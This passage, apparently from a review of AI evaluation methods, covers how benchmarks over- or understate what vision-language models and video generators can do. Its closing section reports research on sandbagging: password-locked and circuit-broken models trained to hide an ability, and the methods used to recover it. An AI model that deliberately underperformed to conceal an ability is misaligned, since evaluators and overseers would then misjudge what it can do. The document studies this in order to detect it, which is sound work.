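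When asked to report all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. No model mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

To separate omission from inability, Shin compares each model with itself on the same case. If $R$ is 1 when the model reports the finding and 0 when it doesn't, the gap for model $m$ and case $i$ is

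$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i},$$

and the average includes only cases where $R^{\text{open}}_{m,i}=1$. A finding that the model misses even under the open instruction therefore doesn't count as an omission.

For the image version, Shin made 48 test images from 12 chest images by adding a yellow star or a faint disc to the left or right lung. Shin asked the models to count pairs of ribs in one condition and to describe everything, including anything unexpected, in the other. When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku mentioned it in 50% of cases and Sonnet in 54%. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79 to 96% of cases.

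Asking a model about anything unexpected might prompt it to invent an object. On images without a star or disc, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time under the open instruction, while the Claude models did so at most 18% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's correct reports may therefore be lucky guesses, although all four models distinguished the altered images from the unaltered ones better than chance.

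A model that leaves out the star may just be following instructions, but Shin replies that human observers miss things for the same reason. In one experiment, people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit, and in a later one, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla added to the image. The comparison shows why such omissions are dangerous, but not whether the models failed to process the star or processed it and left it out. Either way, a test that sets a narrow task will understate what a model can report, while one that asks about each hazard by name will overstate what the model reports in everyday use, where nobody knows which hazard to name.

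Answer length seems to matter. On 24 of the text cases, when the prompt asked only one question, about the nodule, the share of answers reporting the dangerous finding fell from 100% to almost zero, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the answers grew longer and Haiku's rate recovered to 88%, but the OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero.

Shin also tested three flagship models on these cases. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under the narrow instructions, though only 9 of its answers to the work-up request could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96%, and in 96% even when the prompt said that any such mention would count as a failure. Capable models therefore don't all omit the finding, and Shin suspects that the omission depends on how developers weigh obedience against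 safety in training.

The study is limited because it has one author, its cases come from a few templates, and none of its seven models is among the strongest of late 2026. Two language models judged the answers from only the first 1,500 characters of each. When Shin repeated the work-up test three weeks later and gave the judges complete answers, the OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19 to 20% of cases, up from 8 to 9%. The cutoff probably hid some reports, but the rate is still far below the almost 100% under the open instruction.

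### Noticing a flaw and complying anyway

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with flawed requests. Their paper shares the title *Hidden in Plain Sight* with Fu and colleagues' unrelated paper on vision encoders. They paired 654 images with instructions that look reasonable but can't or shouldn't be carried out as given. The object may be missing, several objects may fit the description, the page may contradict itself, or the task may be impossible. One instruction is to put away "the computer" when there are several on the desk.

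OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pointed out the flaw 31.49% of the time and GPT-4o 35.37%. When asked a direct yes-or-no question about the flaw, o3 was right 83.48% of the time and GPT-4o 65.08%. The direct question is easier because it specifies what to look for and random guessing would be right half the time.

The yes-or-no scores of weaker models need particular caution. Every item contains a flaw, so the right answer should always be "no" to questions about whether the object is present and "yes" to questions about whether the page contradicts itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.47% on missing objects and 3.30% on contradictions, about what a model would score by nearly always answering "no". The same bias can't explain o3's results, because o3 scored at least 75% on all four kinds of flaw.

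Yan and colleagues then asked the models to write their reasoning in one block and their final answer in another. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. The gap was 14.53 percentage points for o3 and almost zero for the open models. The open models therefore seem to have missed the flaw, while the proprietary ones often detected it and complied anyway. Part of GPT-4o's gap may come from the two-block format, because a model may leave a problem out of its final answer when its reasoning has already described it. Without the format, GPT-4o's answers identified the flaw much more often, in 35.37% of cases.

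A system prompt that told the models to be cautious and to question requests raised both proprietary models' scores by about 15 points. Requiring them to ask a clarifying question raised accuracy to over 94% for o3 and 96% for GPT-4o. However, a model can infer from this requirement that something is wrong with the request, and a test with only flawed requests can't measure how often a model would object to a sound one.

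Shin ran the missing control in a related experiment. A second model reviewed each narrow radiology report with the original case, and it caught every omitted finding in 24 cases. It raised three false alarms on 24 cases with nothing dangerous to find.

### Scoring without the image

Tests can also overstate a model's ability when it gets the right answer without using the skill being tested. *DatBench* (2026), DatologyAI's review of 33 VLM datasets, gives three examples of questions that models answered without the image. One asks how many stages a mosquito's development has, and the answer, four, is general knowledge. Another asks for the colour of a toilet, and most toilets are white. The third asks how many times the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30, which needs only arithmetic.

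The options can also reveal the answer if only one of them is plausible. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Contamination is also possible.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and left the prompts unchanged. The models' responses seldom mentioned that the images were missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that did not exist, all the models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report similar behaviour in 57.3 to 75.0% of cases for 14 vision-language models.

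Without the images, four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on the six benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three models on three of the benchmarks. The last column shows their accuracy with images on the questions that remained after Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without an image.

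| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
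| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with images on all three benchmarks and the worst without them, so its lead can't come from better guessing.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps sounds worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, but guessing among four options already gives 25%. The share of its above-chance accuracy that it kept is

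$$\frac{47.9-25}{76.0-25}\approx 45\%.$$

Asadi and colleagues stress that, in every case, the models' scores without images were higher than the gain from adding images. This no longer holds for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro once guessing is subtracted, since the model scored 22.9 points above chance from the text alone and images added another 28.1. Still, 22.9 points is a lot for a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

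In the most extreme test, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, because only the model had trained on over half a million questions from the same source. But the result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is possible without any ability to read an X-ray. The model is unlikely to have memorised the test items, because the original text-only version came out a year before the benchmark.

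### How much of a benchmark leaks

Removing every question that some model can answer without the image is a crude remedy, because it also removes questions that models guess correctly. If three models guessed at random among four options, this would remove $1-0.75^3$, or 58%, of a benchmark whose questions all require the image. Asadi and colleagues removed 75% of MMMU-Pro this way. The procedure also changed the order of two models on two benchmarks, but the new differences are at most 2 points on about 500 questions, so chance could explain them.

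Removing the questions that models answered correctly without the image may make the test understate ability instead of overstating it. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. If a model falls back on its text-only answer to one of these questions, that answer is usually wrong, because the filter removed the questions where it was right. Questions with wrong reference answers are also more likely to remain after filtering. Asadi and colleagues say these scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

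Other counts have the same weakness. *DatBench* reports that models could answer over 70% of VQA-v2, an older benchmark, without the image, but it discards an open question if even one of 27 models answers it correctly that way. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, and warns that this count includes lucky guesses.

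A text-only run finds only some of the multi-image questions that can be answered without all their images. *ASTERISM* (2026) describes a November 2026 audit of 32,688 items from 19 benchmarks that contain questions about several images. Only 3.0% of the items could be answered from the question alone, but another 21.2% could be answered with a single image. A further 6.0% were ambiguous or unanswerable, and 2.1% had labelling or scoring errors.

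Not all benchmarks leak this much. The questions in VisualNeedle, for example, can rarely be answered without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) wrote four new questions for each of 540 images from existing benchmarks. Without the images, six open models scored only about 1 to 9%, even on the benchmarks' original questions.

When given the images, all eleven models tested did worst on questions that another AI model had written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions but only 42.0% on these. The new questions are probably harder. Singla and colleagues suggest instead that the new wording removes textual clues, but models scored at most 9% on the original questions without the image, so lost clues can hardly explain a 27-point drop. The new questions are also harder to write correctly, since human reviewers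 had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers.

### Taking away the options

*DatBench* removed the answer options from AI2D and had a language model judge the free-form answers. Average accuracy over 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Guessing explains only a small part of the drop. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$, so a score of 77.56% implies that $k$ is about 70%. The remaining gap of about 30 points, between 70% and 40.53%, must have another cause.

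Multiple-choice options let a model eliminate implausible answers, so its score overstates what it can read from a diagram. The options also clarify the question. Without them, a model may give a true answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "insect" where the reference answer is "beetle", and be marked wrong. An open-ended score may therefore understate the same ability.

When a question makes no sense without answer options, the developers rotate the options and give credit only if the model picks the right one in every position. With four options, this lowers the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 0.4%, but it also penalises small lapses. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right in each position gets credit for only 81% of the questions.

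### Both errors in one benchmark

MMStar shows how the two errors can occur together. Its makers selected 1,500 questions that should require the image. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on MMStar with and without the images.

On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models together did no better with the image than without it. Most of these are not leaks. On 164 of them, every model was wrong both with and without the image, and randomly re-pairing the questions with the text-only results would still put 17.0% of questions in this group. All three models were correct without the image on only 26 questions, and some of those could be luck. The excess over chance was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where general knowledge can replace the image.

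Degtiarev and colleagues also found 134 questions on which all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. Some of these reference answers are probably wrong, in which case models lose marks for being right. On other questions the models share a mistake, since when two of these models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time. The suspect questions were most common in the perception categories. The same benchmark may therefore overstate ability in science and understate it in perception.

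Suppose a model answers 900 of the 1,500 questions correctly and scores 60%. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

- It also answers 200 of those 900 correctly without the image, so only 700 correct answers are evidence that it can see what the question requires.
- It saw the right answer on another 50 questions, but the reference answers were wrong.
- A better prompt would bring out the right answer on 100 more.

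The model has then shown the ability on 850 questions, or 57%. If it could also see what it needed on all 200 questions it can answer blind, the true figure would be 1,050, or 70%. If it could do so on just 50 of them, the true figure would be 60% and would match the reported score only by coincidence. The average alone is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the model can see.

### Separating the two errors

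Asadi and colleagues found that, in text-only runs, GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. They suggest that the model then answers more conservatively and relies less on hidden patterns. A tester who wants to know how much a benchmark leaks should leave the prompt unchanged and count refusals separately from wrong answers. In the MMStar audit, GPT-5 nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions without images, so its low text-only score is weak evidence of whether those questions leak.

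Repeating the run helps separate knowledge from luck. *MMGist* samples eight text-only answers for each question. The order of the options should change between samples, because a model that always chooses B would otherwise look certain of the answer whenever B is right. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), on a Polish benchmark, adds the reverse control by giving the model the image and the options but not the question. If the model still picks the right option, the item doesn't test understanding of the question.

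A model that answers an item correctly from the text alone may still use the image when it has one, so the item is uninformative about vision and should not count as a failure. A model may also have memorised an answer together with its image, in which case it would fail the text-only run but pass the real test without reading the relevant detail. Editing that detail, as with the digits on the house plate, catches this.

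To find abilities that a test understates, a tester can ask each question in several wordings, with and without answer options, let the model answer at length, and retest the best wording on new questions. If the model might leave something out, she needs to try both a narrow and an open instruction on the same images, and include images with nothing to report.

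## Video generators used for vision and reasoning tasks

A video generator doesn't answer in words, so a tester has to present each task as a scene. To test whether it can solve a maze, she supplies a drawing of the maze as the first frame and a prompt describing how the red circle slides along the white path and stops on the green circle. The generator produces the remaining frames, and the red circle's route is the answer. This also works for tasks that don't involve motion, such as finding the edges in a photograph. For that task, the prompt describes the edges turning into black outlines while everything else fades away.

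In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a Google video generator from 2025, on vision and reasoning tasks without training it for any of them. They generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2. They surveyed 62 tasks, making 12 videos per task and judging them by eye. For seven tasks, they used larger sets of images and measured the results.

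In the survey, Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 attempts, completed a small Sudoku in eight, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. It failed to tie a knot or to find a word in a grid of letters. Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. The 12 videos for a task usually came from one picture and one prompt, so the success rate may depend more on that picture than on the task.

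The maze test is stronger evidence. It used 50 random mazes of each size and ten videos per maze. A program tracked the red circle frame by frame and failed any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts in 78% of the 5×5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

### Backgrounds, wordings and frames

In the segmentation test, Veo 3 had to cover every object in a photograph with a flat colour while the background faded to a single shade. The score is the area of overlap between a coloured patch and the real object, divided by their combined area. When the prompt specified a white background, the best frames from ten attempts averaged 0.66. With a green background they averaged 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that green helps because green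 screens are common in video.

Wording made a much bigger difference when Veo 3 had to complete a half-finished grid pattern symmetrically. Across ten prompts, its single-attempt success rate ranged from 8% to 48% for familiar shapes and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. The best prompt was an instruction to reflect the pattern "instantly" along the central vertical axis and leave the existing half unchanged.

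Part of the difference arises because some prompts didn't fully state the task. The prompt that scored 4% asked the model to complete the pattern without mentioning symmetry. But when another prompt clearly asked for a mirror image of the left side, the model still got only 8% of the random patterns right, 60 percentage points below its score with the best prompt. Wording made far less difference in the tests of VLMs.

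The tester also has to decide which frame to count as the answer. Veo 3 tends to keep a scene moving after it has solved the task, so the last frame may no longer show a correct solution that appeared earlier. Scoring the best frame avoids this, but finding that frame requires comparing every frame with the correct answer. An eight-second video has 192 frames, so the best frame in ten attempts is the best of 1,920. The frames within a video are similar, which limits how much luck can raise the score, but the score is still an upper bound that a user without the answer may not reach.

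Wiedemer and colleagues found ways to make the right frame easier to identify. One is to ask for a glowing red dot once the circle reaches the goal. Another is to give the model something harmless to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel in the corner, so that it leaves the solution unchanged.

### The hidden prompt rewriter

In Google's service, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches Veo, and that language model may solve the task. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with the Sudoku. The language model could work out the missing digits and put them in the prompt, so the video generator would only have to draw them.

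The researchers treated the rewriter and the generator as one system. To check whether the video generator contributed to the solutions, they gave the images to a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot navigation task. This makes it unlikely that the rewriter supplied those solutions, but the conclusion depends on the rewriter reading images no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That matters for small mazes, because Gemini outperformed Veo 3 on them when given the mazes as text characters. Running the same generator with and without the rewriter would be a more direct test.

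Whether the rewriter counts as part of the model depends on the claim being made, as it does for the image resizer in a VLM. Someone who claims that video generation is itself a form of reasoning has to exclude the rewriter.

### One success in ten

The maze results are pass@10 scores. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

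$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.14$ and $k=10$, this gives $1-0.86^{10}$, or about 78%. A model that solved each maze on one attempt in seven would match Veo 3's score. Veo 2's 14% is also a pass@10 score and, under the same assumption, corresponds to a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt.

Because real mazes differ in difficulty, Veo 3's pass@10 score of 78% could reflect an average success rate per attempt of anywhere between 14% and 78%. The rate would be 14% if Veo 3 were equally likely to solve every maze, and 78% if it solved 78% of the mazes every time and the rest never. Veo 3 improved substantially with more attempts, which rules out the upper end.

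Luck can also produce a high pass@k. In a maze with three two-way forks, a circle that stayed on the path and turned at random would reach the goal one time in eight, which gives a pass@10 of 74%. Staying on the path is an achievement, since Veo 2 failed mostly by making illegal moves, but it doesn't require planning. A program that follows the paths and turns at random would be a useful baseline.

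The problem is severe for tasks with few possible answers. In one test, Veo 3 had to line up between one and nine animals, and produced the right number within ten attempts for up to 93% of the images. Ten random guesses among nine numbers would include the right one 69% of the time. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a ball rolls down ramps into one of three buckets. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two versions of Nano Banana, which answered by drawing the ball in a bucket or by naming the bucket.

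| Model | Answer | One attempt | Pass@10 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Image | 45.0 | 99.0 | 48.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Image | 37.0 | 98.0 | 48.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Text | 58.0 | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| Random guessing | | 33.3 | 98.3 | 33.3 |

Pass@10 hardly distinguishes the models from guessing here, although their other scores differ widely.

One success in ten attempts counts as a capability if the budget covers ten attempts and there is a way to pick out the right one. A program can check whether a maze route crosses a wall without knowing the solution, so Veo 3 and the checker together solve 78% of the mazes. In the ball task, nothing in ten plausible videos shows which bucket is right. Anyone who picks the correct video must already know the answer, so the success reflects that person's ability rather than the model's. Ten attempts are also expensive, at $32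 per question if each Veo 3.1 video costs $3.20, as Geirhos and colleagues assume.

Majority voting takes the most common result from several attempts, so it can be used without knowing the right answer. On the original drawings of the ball task, Veo 3.1 was right 41.3% of the time with one video and 50.0% with a vote among 20. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. When Veo 3 had to reflect or rotate an object as in an example pair, it scored below the one third expected from guessing, and voting lowered its score further. It did reflect and rotate the objects, but along the wrong axis. A pass@10 score could hide such a bias, because it counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts is right.

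### Sketches and photographs

The original images in the ball task are sketches of black lines and a white circle. Geirhos and colleagues used an image editor to turn each sketch into a photorealistic image of a billiard ball and wooden shelves, with the shelves placed where the lines had been. Veo 3.1's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 41.3% to 59.3%, a larger gain than it got from voting over 20 attempts on the sketches. Using the photorealistic images and voting together raised accuracy to 68.0%.

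The editing could have made the task easier by moving a shelf, for example, so the researchers checked the edited pictures. They also tested versions that looked three-dimensional but had unnatural textures. Most models did not do significantly better on these than on the sketches, which suggests that realism, rather than depth or the editing process, made the difference.

Another experiment helps explain why. When Veo 3.1 animated coloured circles on dashed lines, human raters found objects or lines that appeared, vanished or changed shape in all 100 videos. When the circles became rail wagons and the lines became tracks, 59% of the videos stayed consistent. If a generator can't keep the ramps in place, the test can't fairly measure whether it can predict where the ball would land. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that scores on abstract drawings are often only a lower bound on a model's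 ability. The gain from 41.3% to 59.3% is good evidence of a hidden ability, because the photograph gives no more information about the correct bucket than the sketch does.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers in text, got 96% on the original sketches, so this result doesn't make a video generator the best tool for the task.

### Showing the model an example

Some tasks are hard to describe in words. For example, a map of surface directions uses colour to show which way each surface faces, and many colour codes are possible. In-context learning avoids this problem by putting solved examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested it on two recent generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5.

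Their main test uses a colour change that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. If $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel, from 0 to 255, the new values are

$$r' = 255-b,\qquad g' = g,\qquad b' = (r+128) \bmod 256.$$

A reddish pixel (200, 50, 30) becomes pink (225, 50, 72). The error is the squared difference from the correct image, given as a percentage of the error from leaving the image unchanged. The prompt always states the rule in words, and the examples come from other pictures.

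Researchers tested Omni 1.1 with 32 prompt formats, which varied in how the examples were arranged and in whether the model edited a video, filled in a region, extended a video or generated a new one. With only a text prompt, the model's error was about 100% or higher in almost every format, which is no better than returning the picture unchanged. Adding one example lowered the error in 31 of the 32 formats, so the benefit is unlikely to depend on one favorable layout.

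The prompt's wording may have been part of the problem. It describes the change to the blue channel as a "180-degree color phase shift" on the original red, which few people would recognise as adding 128 and wrapping around at 256. An example could help by clarifying the instruction.

### Recognising a task and learning it

An example can help in two ways. In task recognition, it reveals an ability the model already has by showing which task the user wants done. In task learning, the model infers a new rule from the examples, so they supply part of what it needed, though the ability to learn from them is still the model's own.

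Recognition should bring most of its benefit with the first example, while learning should bring more as examples are added. On the colour task, four examples beat one in 28 of 32 formats for still images, which looks like learning. For videos they did so in 20 of 32, which is not clearly better than chance. But showing only a finished picture helped almost as much as showing it with the original. A model can hardly work out how the colours change without seeing the original, so much of the benefit probably comes from showing the model what the result should look like.

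The maps of surface directions allow a more precise test. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the average angle between the predicted and true directions, both before and after rotating all the predictions together to best fit the truth. The rotation removes errors that come only from using a different colour code. Without examples, Omni 1.1 was off by 72.4 degrees before the rotation and 55.3 after it, so about 17 degrees came from the mismatched code. One example reduced the rotated error to 47.0 degrees and five reduced it to 46.1. Most of the improvement came from the first example, which fits recognition. Seedance 2.5's rotated error fell from 60.9 to 49.3 degrees with five examples, so the examples improved the shapes it drew as well as the colours.

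Performance is still poor in absolute terms. Without examples, Omni 1.1 does only slightly better than the unedited video, which has a rotated error of 57.2 degrees when scored as if it were a map. Specialised models have errors of about 13 to 25 degrees on comparable benchmarks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that curves alone can't separate recognition from learning. A sham control that pairs each original picture with the recoloured version of a different picture would help. If the error fell just as much as it does with the correct pairs, the model would be copying the look of the results rather than working out the rule.

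Adding more examples can also worsen performance. On the ball task, the error was lowest with two or three examples and then rose. The models sometimes blended several examples into one video. In some formats, the examples also share a frame with the test picture, so each added example makes the test picture smaller. A tester who tries only zero and five examples could therefore miss the model's best performance.

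### Examples and repeated attempts together

Hochlehnert and colleagues also combined examples with best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ attempts and keeps the best. With $k$ examples, the error on the colour task roughly followed

$$\text{error}(N,k) \approx A_k\,N^{-b_k},$$

where $A_k$ is the error of a single attempt and $b_k$ measures how quickly further attempts reduce it. The exponent $b_k$ grew with the number of examples, so each method made the other more effective. To take invented values, doubling the attempts cuts the error by 7% if $b_k$ is 0.1 and by 19% if it is 0.3. A tester who tries examples and repeated sampling separately and adds up the gains would then underestimate what they achieve together.

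These figures assume a perfect judge who compares every attempt with the correct image and keeps the closest. In real use there is no correct image to compare against, so the figures are an upper bound on what a real selection method could achieve. The evidence for the interaction comes only from colour changes of this kind.

Researchers can also test a video generator without having it generate a video. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave a small open model, Wan 2.1, the end of a clip and three continuations of the same event from different camera positions. They added noise to each continuation and measured how well the model could remove it. The model made the smallest error on the correct continuation in 197 of 198 cases. Since the correct continuation also looks most like the frames before it, the model may need to do little more than match the view, but the method could be useful for testing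 harder choices.

### Low averages and faulty routes

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about Veo 3 and its competitors in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 items in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Six models each generated six videos per item, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each video from 0 to 4 on five qualities. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. The models did best on visual stability and worst on following the instructions, where none scored above 0.6.

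Guo and colleagues describe video models as "not yet reliable" reasoners that often favour a plausible picture over a correct one. For example, when asked to manipulate a cucumber, Veo 3 generated a new one instead of using the one in the scene. Their conclusion is compatible with the maze results, because MME-CoF averages all attempts while pass@10 needs only one success. The low scores are weaker evidence that an ability is absent, because each item had only one prompt and the grades include camera steadiness and framing, which a model can get wrong while solving the task.

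Later benchmarks found that judging only the final frame can also overstate a model's ability. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 tasks in which the intermediate steps matter. Veo 3.1 solved 66% of them when judged by the last frame, but 30% when judged by the whole video. Sora 2's score fell from 70% to 24%. Veo 3 shows the same problem in the survey by Wiedemer and colleagues. It used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) measures this gap for 11 generators by subtracting a score for the events in a video from a score for its static content.

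How much a faulty process matters depends on the task. In a maze, the route is the answer, so a route through a wall is wrong. The 78% for mazes does not include such routes, because the checking program looked at the route. In a sum on a whiteboard, the final number can be right even if the generator garbles the working, although a language model may have supplied that number.

Scores that grade the whole process can also understate ability. The full VIPER benchmark has 309 items and requires every sampled frame to obey the rules of the task. Sora 2 passed 23.3% of items and Veo 3.1 passed 20.3%. A generator that delivers checkmate and then keeps moving pieces fails, even though it found the right move. Veo 3.1's pass rate also fell from 28.2% to 15.4% when the sampling rate rose from one frame every two seconds to two frames per second. With eight attempts per item at the usual one frame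 per second, Veo 3.1 reached 43.2% and Sora 2 reached 58.6%, so single-attempt scores missed much of what these models could produce.

Telling a model how to solve the task gives mixed results. *MME-CoF-Pro* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the necessary steps for each of 303 items and scores each video by the share of steps it completes. The best of seven models, Veo 3.1, averaged about 56%, but this includes credit for partial solutions, so it isn't the share of items solved. When the prompt described the key steps, Veo 3.1's score on visual details rose by 18.6 points, but its score on robot manipulation did not improve. Such hints often made videos less consistent or added invented events. Arrows and boxes drawn on the picture helped with some structured tasks, but the generators sometimes treated them as objects in the scene. A higher score with written steps is weak evidence of a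 hidden ability to reason, because the prompt already contains much of the reasoning.

Some systems generate a video as an intermediate step, and another model answers from it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a coherent but unsupported video can make the answer look well grounded. To check for this, a tester can replace the video with one that shows a different outcome, and if the answer stays the same, it did not come from the video.

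## Elicitation methods tried on models with a known hidden ability

If cropping the image, changing the prompt or adding a solved example raises a model's score, the tester learns that the model could do better, but if nothing raises it, she can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or her methods are too weak. To measure how often a method misses an ability, she has to try it on models known to have one.

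Suppose a method brings out a hidden ability with probability $r$ and never seems to find one that is absent. If the probability that a model is hiding the ability was $p$ before the search, then after a search that finds nothing it is

$$P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and a tester tries to elicit it and fails. If her method works nine times in ten on models that have the ability, the chance falls to 2.4%, but if it works only three times in ten, the chance falls only to 15%. She therefore needs to know the method's success rate to judge how much a failure should reassure her.

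Researchers estimate $r$ with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property. Here, that property is an ability that stays hidden under ordinary prompts but that the researchers can switch on. The estimate applies to another model only if that model's ability would be hidden in a similar way.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained text models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Testing a model with the password shows that the ability is still there and how strong it is. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password.

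A password is useful for showing that a model has a hidden ability because it contains no help with the task. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it provides the capability itself. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

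Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution.

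When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both code and maths, training it on demonstrations from one also unlocked the other, even if each had its own password. But demonstrations from a domain where the model was not locked did little. This matters for dangerous-capability tests because a model might hide only the dangerous skill, and a tester may have only harmless demonstrations to train it on.

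Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Training the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised their performance above Llama-7B's own but often left it far below their performance with the password, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this result weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

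A tester who has no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. In one version, researchers had the locked model write solutions to 640 problems, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on code. It worked much less well on maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved maths problems, which left few correct solutions to reward. When the locked model imitated random output, reinforcement learning recovered no performance. Li and Liu's equation implies the same limit, since a reward can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives.

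These results probably overstate how well fine-tuning would work on a naturally hidden ability. A password is a simple switch, while a real model's ability might be hidden in ways that depend on the context. On most tasks, the locked models also learned to imitate, when given the password, a separate model trained for that task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to reach. A partial check used very small models trained from scratch in the locked state on a toy task. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still few overall.

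### Cheaper methods and where they fail

For *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made two kinds of model organism, password-locked models and circuit-broken models. Circuit-broken models are trained so that their internal processing is disrupted unless the password is present. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several elicitation methods on both kinds.

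- **Prefill.** The tester writes the first words of the reply and the model continues.
- **Five examples.** The prompt includes five solved questions.
- **Noise injection.** The tester adds small random numbers to all the model's weights. This could help if whatever hides the ability is more fragile than the ability itself.
- **Fine-tuning.** The tester trains the model on correct demonstrations, changing either all its weights or, in the cheaper LoRA method, a small set of added ones.

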